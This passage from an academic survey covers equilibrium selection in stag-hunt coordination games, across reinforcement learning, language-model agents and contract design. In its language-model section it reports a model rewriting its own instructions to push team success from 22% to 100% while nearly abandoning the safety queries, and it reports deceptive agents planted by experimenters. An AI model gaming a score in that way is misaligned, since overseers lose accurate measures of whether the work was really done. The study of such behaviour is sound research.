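Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht published in 2023, builds optimism into the policy update without changing the rewards. It is meant for games in which all players agree on the best outcome. Each learner estimates the value of every combination of actions, then improves its policy as if the others will choose the actions that are best for it. A hunter therefore compares 4 for stag with 3 for hare and moves towards stag from any starting point. In the climbing game, each player compares 11, the best result of A, with at most 7 from any other action.

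This rule assumes payoff dominance, so its success depends on the others reasoning the same way. A hunter who follows it beside an ordinary learner may keep hunting stag alone. In the battle of the sexes, the concert-lover would go to the concert and the football fan to the match, so they would fail to coordinate. Estimating every combination of actions also takes a lot of computation in large groups, since ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations.

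### Shaping how a partner learns

A learner can also influence its partner's future policy. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 with LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). A LOLA learner predicts how its own policy will affect its partner's next update, and accounts for the resulting gain or loss when it adjusts its policy.

In the running game, the first hunter's expected payoff is

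2 − 2p₁ + p₂ + 3p₁p₂.

If p₂ rises slightly, his payoff rises at a rate of 1 + 3p₁. His own probability also affects how much p₂ will rise. If the partner's next step is η times the partner's gradient, a small increase in p₁ raises that step by 3η times as much. LOLA therefore adds

3η(1 + 3p₁)

to the ordinary gradient, 3p₂ − 2. The extra term is always positive, so it pushes the hunter towards stag wherever he starts. If both hunters use the rule with η = 0.1, the boundary falls from p₁ + p₂ = 4/3 to about 0.87, and the stag basin grows from 22% to 62%. Two hunters who start at 1/2 now learn to hunt stag.

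The correction works because a hunter gains when his partner hunts stag, whatever he hunts himself. In Aumann's argument, the same feature of the payoffs makes promises unreliable. But to affect what his partner learns, a hunter has to hunt stag more often, not just promise to.

Researchers later modified LOLA to make it more stable and consistent. Meta-MAPG, which Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for several future updates by both the learner and its partner. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested whether it changes the equilibrium that learners reach. They started pairs of learners in a stag hunt from 441 points on a grid. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of the points and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. They counted a point as successful if at least half its runs cooperated. By that measure, 72 points switched from failure to success under Meta-MAPG, and none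 switched from success to failure.

In a separate comparison over 100 random seeds, ordinary learning succeeded 27% of the time. Anticipating only one's own learning left that rate unchanged, while anticipating only the partner's learning raised it to 42%, the same as the full method. Making the correction stronger raised the rate further, to 63% at the highest setting. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the full method raised the success rate from 8% to 37%.

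The correction generally doesn't disappear at an equilibrium, so learners that keep using it may settle somewhere else. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching it off once the learners have entered the right basin, after which ordinary learning can take them to the equilibrium. In their stag hunt, switching it off made no detectable difference. The success rate was 42.5% with it switched off and 41.25% with it left on.

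These results come from very small games, and the evidence from neural networks is much weaker. One test used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks must work together to deliver soup. Learners that anticipated only their partner's updates averaged 4.8 points, compared with 3.1 for ordinary learners. But almost all of that 4.8 came from one run of 25, which scored 117, while the other 24 averaged about 0.1. With every method, more than half of the runs scored nothing. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods tested ended in defection.

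### Attitudes to risk

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) changed the learners' attitude to risk instead. Their learners estimate values with a linear formula rather than a neural network. The learners make noisy choices, as in logit equilibrium, and can also be averse to uncertainty about what their partners will do.

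In their stag hunt, both players get 4 for hunting stag together, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Gonzales and colleagues call hare risk-dominant, but each player loses 2 by leaving either equilibrium, so the payoffs alone produce a tie. A risk-neutral player's threshold is 1/2. One of the measures of risk in the paper values an uncertain payoff u at

−(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τu)],

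where E is the average over the partner's actions and a higher τ means more caution. The threshold is then 1/(1 + e^(−2τ)), which rises to 0.73 at τ = 0.5 and 0.88 at τ = 1. (The experiments label the scale the other way round, with the lowest values for the most cautious learners.)

The learners played this game on a 9 × 9 grid, where they had to collect a stag or a hare before meeting. Hares were close to the starting points and stags were in the corners. The most cautious learners settled on hare, with a combined return of about 20 per episode. The least cautious settled on stag, with a return of about 60, and risk-neutral learners also reached the stag equilibrium. This matches the direction predicted by the thresholds, but Gonzales and colleagues used only one training seed, so chance may have affected the results. In people, however, Dal Bó and colleagues found little sign that risk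 aversion causes them to choose hare.

The cautious learners coped better when a partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its policy. However, the comparison measures the share of its original return that each pair kept, so a stag pair that starts at 60 could lose two-thirds of its return and still have as much as a hare pair that loses nothing. The Overcooked results are more favourable to caution because pairs with different attitudes to risk started from similar returns. When the partner's action was replaced 30% of the time, moderately cautious learners kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral ones kept less than 40%.

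Gonzales and colleagues also argue that learners should avoid computing a Nash equilibrium at every step, because small errors can change which one they select. Suppose two players get 1 for matching on the first action and α for matching on the second. Both payoff dominance and risk dominance select the first equilibrium when α is just below 1 and the second when it is just above. A learner that estimates α with some error may keep switching between them. A rule with a single equilibrium that varies smoothly with the payoffs avoids these jumps. But when α is exactly 1, the actions are interchangeable, so the rule must have both players choose at random, and they match only half the time.

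### Agents trained apart

Learners that coordinate perfectly during training can still fail with a new partner. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two players each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. In one training run, a pair may learn always to send the first symbol, while in another run a pair learns always to send the second. Both pairs score 1, but a player from one pair matched with a player from the other scores 0. This failure does not show up in the average training score, so researchers measure cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs play together.

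Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another limited hints and try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. Agents that train in self-play, with copies of themselves or regular partners, can develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that means "play the leftmost card", which would mislead a partner that doesn't share the code.

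To prevent such codes, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020) train agents to do well when the partner may have different labels for equivalent parts of the game. In their lever game, two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play finds one of the nine. If two separately trained agents have each settled on one at random, they will match only one time in nine.

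Other-Play chooses the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, φ(π))],

where J is the team's average score, φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and φ(π) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. Relabelling can swap the nine equal levers, so an agent that always chooses one of them has an expected score of only 1/9. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so both players can find it, and choosing it scores 0.9. The selected equilibrium is not payoff-dominant, but it is the best one that strangers can reach without relying on labels.

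The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles which colours each player sees during training. A code based on "blue" then fails because the partner may see blue as another colour. Hu and colleagues found in experiments that the resulting agents could cooperate with separately trained agents and with people.

Like Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the method treats equivalent actions alike, so it would have each driver on the narrow road choose a side at random. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues supplied in advance, though they suggested that a program might learn to find the symmetries itself.

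Johannes Treutlein and colleagues identified another problem in 2021. Several Other-Play policies may be equally good but not work together. Suppose the lever game had an eleventh lever that paid 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff would match the tenth's, but the two levers would not be interchangeable. One training run could settle on the tenth and another on the eleventh, so the players would need a further rule to break the tie.

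*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) lists several later approaches. Off-belief learning first trains agents to take past actions at face value, so that a hint of "blue" means only that certain cards are blue. Further stages allow more interpretation. K-level reasoning also builds up in stages, with each level learning to respond to the one below. Trajectory diversity trains an agent with a varied set of partners, so that it can't rely on one partner's habits.

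Researchers usually test these methods by pairing agents that were trained identically except for the random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions whether this test is sufficient. Two teams that implement the same method separately may also choose different network designs and training settings, and coordination across seeds doesn't show that the two teams' agents would coordinate with each other.

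A cross-play score also has to measure how well the pair does. In Gonzales and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, cautious agents often earned two to three times as much reward as their unfamiliar partners. But both cooks received the same reward for a delivered soup, so the difference must have come from the smaller rewards for intermediate steps. That difference shows which cook did more of the rewarded work, not whether the pair delivered more soup than another pair would have.

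Agents can disagree about conventions even when they learned them from people. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small game of Hanabi between two language models in which one model's hint covered both a playable card and a useless one. The other model treated every hinted card as worth playing, as many human players do, and played the useless one.

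## Language-model agents in coordination games

To have a language model play a stag hunt, an experimenter describes the game in a prompt, the text the model receives, and asks for a choice. Reinforcement learners change their policies as they play, but a language model's weights, the numbers set when it was trained to predict text and then follow instructions, usually stay fixed during the game. The model can still adapt, because the prompt for each round normally includes what everyone did in earlier rounds.

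A language-model agent's choice depends on its training text, the wording of its instructions and the history in its prompt. The training text probably includes many analyses of the stag hunt. Agents built on the same model differ only in their prompts, so they are likely to make similar choices.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, in 51,906 runs. Six were coordination games, including a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the running example. A riskier version gave each player 5 if both hunted stag and 3 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 4 and the stag hunter got 0. These payoffs raise the switching threshold from 2/3 to 3/4.

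In the coordination games, the models made matching choices at similar rates, from 62% to 85%. But two players who both hunt hare match just as two who both hunt stag do, and the reported rates don't separate these outcomes. The average also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't. We therefore can't determine from these rates whether the models followed payoff dominance or risk dominance, or whether the riskier payoffs made them more cautious.

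Affonso labelled the actions with neutral letters, such as J and F, and randomised both the letters and their order. This prevents a preference for one letter from biasing the averages, but it does not show how strong such preferences are. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story and the stated goals, but did not do so on a large scale.

The models differed much more in ten other games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

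Some of these differences may come from the opponents. Nine of the more advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other sixteen also played one another. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both usually cooperated after a cooperative move and rarely did so after a defection. If Haiku had kept its own response rates but faced Opus's mix of moves, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, closing nearly half the gap between them. However, Opus's opponents cooperated more partly because Opus cooperated first.

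### Query or work locally

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a stag hunt as a work task. Two agents each choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can discover which, by making a query that lowers the partner's payoff by 0.10, and the partner can then send a warning. An agent that queries also gives up a local task worth 0.35. Each agent gets 0.15 if its choice is right and another 0.50 if both are right. If agents send and use every warning, and can't choose correctly without one, the payoffs are as follows.

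| | Partner queries | Partner works locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Work locally** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If the partner queries with probability p, querying yields −0.10 + 0.65p and working locally yields 0.35 + 0.15p. Querying is therefore better only when p is above 0.90. The deviation losses are 0.05 at the querying equilibrium and 0.45 at the local-work equilibrium, so working locally is strongly risk-dominant.

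OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless queried every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 90% of the time. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, queried 27% of the time and mostly worked locally. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 queried 51% of the time but never earned the local reward, so many of its other responses were probably invalid rather than cautious. Each figure comes from 45 episodes.

Sol and Opus may have been very confident in their partners, but their behavior at higher querying costs suggests that they looked for the best joint plan, as in Sugden's team reasoning, even where that plan was not an equilibrium. Above a cost of 0.15, each agent does better by working locally, whatever its partner does. Until the cost reaches 0.30, though, both do better if both query than if neither does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at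 0.40. Opus also moved away from querying around 0.30.

In a separate test, Malenfant made the partner certain to query and varied the agent's share of the team reward. Sol never queried when its share was slightly too small for querying to raise its own payoff, and always queried when the share was just large enough. Opus queried in 46% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, they gave priority to protecting the partner from an unsafe choice. An agent that queries therefore does not necessarily trust its partner. Neither test varied the partner's probability of querying, so neither is a direct test of the 0.90 threshold.

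A high team score doesn't prove that agents are cooperating. When Malenfant had Muse revise its own instructions to raise the score, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped querying. The option with the highest visible value had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to avoid it. Once Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%.

### One word before the hunt

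Talking beforehand helps small groups of people coordinate, and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a large effect on language models. In a four-player stag hunt, groups of four different models cooperated 0% of the time without messages and 96.7% of the time when each agent could first broadcast one word. In groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, messages raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%.

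Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is uninformative if a hare hunter also gains when others hunt stag. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up study, gives payoffs for the four-player game that avoid this problem. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a stag hunter gets 0 if anyone hunts hare. A hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others, so this game is an easier test of promises than the stag hunt used as the running example.

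Messages can also lower payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou tested them in a repeated public-goods game, in which four players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. The pot was split equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token he contributed and had a reason to promise a contribution and then hold back. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, a contributor got back the whole token, and messages raised contributions to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480.

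The same study shows that the history in a prompt can matter a lot. Some agents first played short games that mostly rewarded defection, and another model wrote strategic lessons from those games into their later prompts. These agents then earned an average of 154 in the public-goods game, compared with 212 for agents who had played no earlier games. Agents who played the same sequence but received bland advice instead of the lessons earned 251. The written lessons, rather than the earlier games, therefore seem to have lowered earnings.

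### When messages are false

A player in the four-player game should hunt stag if the chance that all three others will do so is above 0.3. At this threshold, the global game selects hare, but Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance selects stag. With honest messages, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds.

El Mir and colleagues then made one agent always announce stag but hunt hare. This made the payoff of 10 impossible, because it requires all four agents to hunt stag. The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually switched to hare permanently after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama models often kept hunting stag. Models that tended to switch earned an average of 2.42 per round, compared with 0.45 for those that tended to persist.

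El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types, but GPT-4o doesn't fit the description well. It switched permanently in every trial with four players, but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six.

A stag hunt can fail even when the agents choose well. In Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), *Be Careful Who You Trust*, five copies of the same model chose in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three hunted stag. A program reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them, and the reversed choices counted towards the result. As the share of agents with reversed choices rose from 20% to 80%, the success rate fell from 97% to 12%. If the agents' original choices had counted instead, it would have fallen only to 78%.

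The program's reversals therefore directly caused most of the decline. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three of those choices, only two stag choices remain. The smaller decline in the agents' original choices is better evidence of how they responded to false reports, although the experiment had no matching five-player groups without reversals.

### What agents know about the group

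Even honest messages can fail to get agents to hunt stag together if the agents know that some messages are hidden from them. El Mir and colleagues arranged the four agents in a ring, so that each saw only its two neighbours' messages. All four hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt disclosed this, and in every round when it did not. In a star, where the agents at the edge saw only the central agent's messages, the rates were 0% with disclosure and 80% without. El Mir and colleagues suggest that disclosure makes agents suspicious of players whose messages they can't see.

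However, the prompts without disclosure also left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, success was 70% with the fuller prompt and 100% with the shorter one. Part of the difference may therefore come from omitting the number of players, since choosing stag is riskier in a larger group.

Past actions are another source of information. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran 1,080 episodes of six games with ten copies of a small model, qwen2.5:7b. The agents exchanged no messages. Each saw a summary of the group's last result, and some also saw what particular agents had done.

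In the stag hunt, the agents reached the better equilibrium under almost any amount of disclosure, even though success required all ten to choose stag. The four different models, by contrast, failed completely without messages. One likely reason for the difference is that copies of a model with nearly the same prompt tend to give the same answer. If they all start with stag, the history gives them a reason to continue.

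More information tended to raise the group's payoff in a game of discovery and in one where the agents had to reach a target sum together. It tended to lower the payoff in two public-goods games and a game about avoiding a crowded bar, because agents copied one another's free-riding or went to the bar at the same time. Ilami and Heydari report a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between the three games with aligned incentives and the three without. That is the smallest value their one-sided test can give with only three games of each kind, so the pattern needs testing in more games and with other models.

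### Conventions in a population

In some coordination problems, all the equilibria are equally good and the players only need to choose the same one. Ilami and Heydari cite work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) on how shared conventions and collective biases emerge in populations of language models. A population has a collective bias if it tends to settle on one convention even though its members individually have no preference.

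A small difference in how agents respond to failure is enough to produce such a bias. Suppose agents in a large population meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for something. Half start with A and half with B. After a mismatch, an agent using A switches with probability 0.5, and an agent using B switches with probability 0.6. The share using A rises to 99% in about 45 rounds. Testing agents individually before they have any history would not reveal the bias, because they have no preference at that point.

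A committed minority that always uses the rival name can overturn a convention, but the size it needs depends on how the others learn, so no single critical size applies to every model and every amount of memory. Suppose each of the other agents looks at the last choices of three random agents and adopts the majority's name. If a share x of the population uses the rival name, an agent adopts it with probability 3x² − 2x³. In a very large population, a committed minority of 10% raises the rival's total share only to about 17%, while any minority above 1/9, or about 11%, eventually wins over everyone. If agents look at five others, the minority must be about 17%, and if they see the whole population, it must be more than half.

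### Selection by entropy

Developers also combine several language models to solve one problem, for instance by having one propose an answer and another criticise it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that such teams are often unreliable because there are several self-consistent ways of working together and nothing selects one of them. Their method rewards each agent for its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads probability over its actions. The result is a form of logit equilibrium in which the noise level τ can differ between agents and situations.

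If τ is large enough compared with how strongly the agents' choices affect one another, there is only one equilibrium. In the running stag hunt, a hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability p would hunt stag with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(3p − 2)/τ)).

A small rise in p raises this probability by at most 3/(4τ) times as much, so a τ above 3/4 guarantees a single equilibrium. That equilibrium can still be a poor one. At τ = 1, each hunter goes for stag about 20% of the time and averages about 1.9, less than the 2 each would get if both always hunted hare.

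One version of DICE leaves the models' weights fixed and learns how to adjust their prompts. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, it was 4.3 percentage points more accurate on average than other methods that adjust prompts. Another version, which also trains a small part of the weights, beat comparable training methods by 8.5 points. Accuracy doesn't measure which equilibrium the agents reached, so better prompts or training could explain part of these gains. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for uniqueness may be too strict for large language models and treat it mainly as a guide to design.

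### Which findings recur

The most consistent finding is that agents respond to the behaviour they see in their prompts. They did so in Affonso's repeated games, after the false promises in El Mir and colleagues' experiment, and in all six of Ilami and Heydari's games. Models also repeatedly differ from one another under the same rules and payoffs. There is some evidence that similar models coordinate more easily. Without messages, Madmoun and Lahlou's same-family pairs did better than their fully mixed groups. Most of the sixteen models that Affonso paired with one another cooperated about as much with copies of themselves as with other models, or more, though Affonso doesn't report this comparison separately for the stag hunt. The evidence that one-word messages help comes only from Madmoun and Lahlou's study, because El Mir and colleagues allowed messages in every condition.

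These results don't establish payoff dominance or risk dominance as a general rule for language models. Most of the games are small and well known, so a model may be recalling a textbook answer. The prompts often make recall more likely by stating every payoff and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Madmoun and Lahlou classified reasoning from agents given bland advice in a public-goods game, and 83% of it was generic or role-play. Even the most advanced models behaved very differently from one another in Malenfant's query game, which is less familiar.

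The results also become outdated quickly. The newest OpenAI model in Affonso's comparison was GPT-5.4, but Malenfant tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same year. Cooperation can rise or fall sharply between model generations, so a company that upgrades its agents' model can't assume they will settle on the same equilibrium as before.

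## Incentives that remove the bad equilibria

A designer who can change the payoffs may not need to predict which equilibrium the players will reach, because he can try to remove all but the one he wants. This is harder than making a good outcome an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is already an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, and the designer has to remove that one. Economists call it unique implementation when payments or rules make the desired outcome the only equilibrium.

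### A guarantee that costs nothing

Suppose the landowner promises 2.1 to any hunter who hunts stag alone.

| With the guarantee | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 2.1, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 2.1 | 2, 2 |

Like the earlier promise of 2.5, this makes stag the better choice whatever the partner does, so both hunters choose it and the landowner pays nothing. The landowner could make the promise to only one hunter, because the other would work out that his partner will hunt stag, and would then prefer stag too.

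Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) give the general theory in *K-Implementation*, first published in 2004. Their outsider can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but he can promise payments that depend on what everybody does. They assume only that players avoid dominated strategies. The price of bringing about an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. To get the first hunter to hunt stag and the second to hunt hare, the landowner would have to pay 3, because the first could gain 2 by switching and the second could gain 1. The price is zero for a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching alone, and positive for every other outcome.

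The method can select bad equilibria equally well. A promise of 1.1 to any hare hunter whose partner hunts stag would make hare dominant, also for free. The method can also settle games in which the payoffs favour neither equilibrium. On the narrow road, where each driver loses 10 in a mismatch, promising one driver 12 if he keeps left and the other doesn't makes left his better choice whatever the other does. The other driver then keeps left too.

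Deposit insurance works in a similar way. In Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, a run can bring down a sound bank, and insurance backed by the government's power to tax prevents it. In the earlier bank example, a depositor who stays gets 0.4 minus the share of depositors who withdraw, and one who withdraws gets 0. If the government guarantees that anyone who stays gets at least slightly more than 0, staying is always better, so nobody runs and the government pays nothing. The guarantee costs nothing only if everyone staying was already an equilibrium without it. If the bank's investments do so badly that the 0.4 becomes −0.2, the government has to pay even when everyone stays.

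It also requires a payer whom the players trust. A hunter promised 2.1 must be more than 95% sure that the landowner will pay. A hunter promised 4 need only be more than 50% sure, but large promises can make it profitable to stage a failure. Two hunters who share their takings get 8 from hunting the stag together. If the guarantee were above 5, they would get more by having one hunt the stag alone and collect the payment while the other caught a hare worth 3. Deposit insurance creates a related problem, because insured depositors have less reason to care about the risks their bank takes.

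Finally, the landowner has to see what each hunter did. Otherwise a hare hunter could claim to have spent the day waiting for the stag.

### When the designer sees only the result

Employers often can't observe effort. In 2004, Eyal Winter studied a firm that sees only whether a team's project succeeds and pays bonuses for success. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.1 if neither of two workers makes an effort, 0.4 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Effort costs a worker 1.

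A worker's effort raises the probability of success by 0.5 if his colleague works, so a bonus of 2 is just enough to make it worthwhile. If his colleague shirks, his effort adds only 0.3, and he needs a bonus of 10/3, or about 3.33. With bonuses of 2 each, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. Raising the bonuses to 2.1 makes both equilibria strict, but a worker should still work only if he is more than 88% confident that his colleague will.

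The firm can't offer a lone worker the hunters' guarantee, because it doesn't know who worked. Paying both workers after a failure would make shirking more attractive. The firm can instead pay one worker slightly more than 10/3 and the other slightly more than 2. The first then works whatever his colleague does, and the second works too because he knows this.

The workers are identical, but one gets a bonus two-thirds larger than the other's. Equal bonuses would also rule out shirking, but both would have to be above 10/3. When both work, the firm expects to pay 0.9 × (10/3 + 2), or 4.8, under the unequal scheme and 6 under the equal one. Bonuses of 2 each would cost 3.6 but leave shirking possible, so ruling it out adds 1.2 to the firm's expected cost.

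Whether certainty is worth that much depends on how likely the workers are to coordinate without it. If success is worth 20 to the firm, the unequal scheme gives an expected profit of 13.2. Bonuses of 2 each give 14.4 if both work but only 1.6 if both shirk. The cheaper scheme is better only if the firm is more than about 91% confident that both will work.

A tiny difference between workers can decide who gets the larger bonus. If effort costs one worker 0.99 and the other 1, the cheapest scheme gives the larger bonus to the worker with the lower cost.

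### Divide and conquer

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, analysed a principal who makes separate deals with several agents whose choices affect one another. The principal can see whether each agent takes part, but each agent's payment depends only on their own choice.

Halac's (2024) lecture on this literature, *Contracting for Coordination*, illustrates the solution with two agents. Each loses 1 if both take part and 2 if he takes part alone. Paying each agent 1 to take part makes joint participation an equilibrium. To make it the only equilibrium, the principal pays one agent slightly more than 2, so that he takes part whatever the other does, and pays the other slightly more than 1.

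With more agents, the principal puts them in an order and pays each one enough that he would take part even if only those ahead of him did. Suppose joining a network costs each of ten people 10, less 1 for every other person who joins. If the principal pays each person 1, or 10 in total, everyone joining is an equilibrium. To remove the other equilibria, the principal must pay slightly more than 10 to the first person, 9 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last, for a total of just over 55. Doing this with equal payments would take just over 100.

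This extra cost arises only when participation becomes more attractive as others join. If it becomes less attractive, as with a crowded road, the cheapest payments that make full participation an equilibrium also make it the only one.

When agents differ, the order in which a firm reassures them affects its cost. Halac describes work with Ilan Kremer and Winter on a firm that needs 30 units of capital, 20 from one investor and 10 from another. The project succeeds with probability x/30 if they invest x units, and a safe asset returns 10%. If the firm reassures the large investor first, it must offer him 15%, because his money alone gives the project a two-thirds chance of success. The small investor then accepts 10%, and the total cost is 4 units. In the reverse order, the small investor needs 30%, and the cost rises to 5 units. The firm therefore pays the higher rate to the investor with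 more money.

The running game shows how the cost depends on the potential. If the landowner pays only for hunting stag and can't make the payment depend on what the partner does, he has to pay one hunter slightly more than 2. The other will then hunt stag even if the landowner charges him almost 1 for it, so the net cost is slightly more than 1. The potential also falls by 1, from 2 at the hare equilibrium to 1 at the stag equilibrium. The two amounts match because, when the hunters switch to stag one after the other, each switch changes that hunter's payoff by exactly as much as it changes the potential, and the contracts have to make up the total loss.

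A landowner who expected the hunters to reach the equilibrium with the highest potential would also need to spend slightly more than 1, for example by paying each of them a little over 0.5. He could then pay the hunters equally, but he wouldn't save money. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* extends this to games in which each player's payoff changes are a fixed multiple of the change in potential. It shows that a particular divide-and-conquer scheme is optimal under every selection rule more pessimistic than maximising the potential.

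### Keeping the contracts private

In Winter's problem, everyone knows everyone else's bonus. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) show in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that a firm can ensure effort more cheaply, and pay identical workers equally, by keeping bonuses private.

The saving comes from making each worker unsure of his position in the order. A worker who thinks he is equally likely to be first or second expects his effort to raise the probability of success by the average of 0.3 and 0.5, which is 0.4. A bonus of slightly more than 2.5 is then enough. Simply announcing bonuses of 2.51 for both would not work, because a worker who expects his colleague to shirk would still need more than 3.33. The firm has to create the uncertainty:

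1. It secretly draws a whole number from 1 to 100 and picks one worker at random as the leader. The leader receives that number and the follower receives the next one up. Neither learns which role he has.
2. A worker with number 1 must be the leader. He gets slightly more than 10/3, so he works whatever his colleague does.
3. A worker with number 2 knows that his colleague has 1 or 3, with equal probability. The colleague with number 1 will work, so a bonus of slightly more than 2.5 is enough even if the one with number 3 would shirk.
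4. The same reasoning covers number 3, then 4, and so on up to 100. A worker with number 101 must be the follower and needs only slightly more than 2.

Both workers almost always have numbers from 2 to 100 and get the same bonus. The table gives the firm's expected cost when both work, ignoring the small amounts needed to break ties.

| Bonuses | Expected cost | Can both shirk in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
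| **2 each** | 3.6 | Yes |
| **10/3 each, public** | 6.0 | No |
| **10/3 and 2, public** | 4.8 | No |
| **Nearly always 2.5 each, private** | 4.5 | No |

The chain of reasoning resembles the one created by the hunters' radio messages, except that the firm creates it on purpose and gives each worker the same even odds as a player at the cut-off in a global game. Working becomes risk-dominant above the same bonus, 2.5. The firm therefore pays what it would pay if it relied on workers to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, but it no longer has to rely on that.

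The scheme depends on secrecy about individual bonuses. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove the terms of their contracts to one another, the firm can do no better than with public contracts. They suggest this may help explain why many employers discourage staff from discussing pay. In their model, rules that make pay public would increase pay inequality between identical workers. The model leaves out other reasons for unequal pay, such as prejudice, which openness might reduce.

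The workers must also trust the lottery. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an agent who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change his beliefs about the others' offers. In the two-agent example, this is because the principal can secretly cut the first agent's payment from 2 to 1, and he will still take part if he expects the second to. A firm that wants to use private contracts therefore has to commit to the whole scheme in advance.

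Variation in contracts can also remove bad equilibria when a worker cares about how his results affect his reputation. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for the employer's bonuses. They must be high enough to keep the equilibrium in which the worker always makes an effort, and they must vary enough to eliminate the others.

### When the designer doesn't know the players' preferences

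All of these contracts require the designer to know the payoffs. In the 1970s, Eric Maskin asked what a designer can achieve when the players know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't. The designer writes the rules of a game and wants every Nash equilibrium to lead to the right outcome, whatever the players' preferences are.

Maskin found a condition that any such goal must satisfy. Suppose an outcome is right under one set of preferences, and the preferences then change. If no player now prefers to that outcome any alternative that he didn't prefer to it before, the outcome must still be right. Otherwise the old equilibrium would lead to the wrong result, since no player would have gained a reason to deviate from it.

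The judgement of Solomon fails Maskin's condition. Two women, Anna and Bess, claim a baby. The real mother would rather give the baby up than see it killed, while the other woman would rather see it killed than lose it. If Anna is the mother, the right outcome is to give her the baby. Now suppose Bess is the mother. Anna still likes that outcome best, and Bess, who ranked it last before, now prefers it to the baby's death. Maskin's condition would therefore still require the baby to go to Anna. So if the only possible outcomes are to give the baby to one of the women or to kill it, no set of rules can ensure the right verdict in every equilibrium.

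With at least three players, the condition is also sufficient, provided that any outcome that all players, or all but one, like best satisfies the goal. In the usual proof, each player reports everyone's preferences and names an outcome and a whole number. If the reports agree, the players get the right outcome for those preferences. If only one player dissents, he can get a different outcome only if, according to the others' report, he would not prefer it. If more players disagree, the one who named the highest number chooses the outcome.

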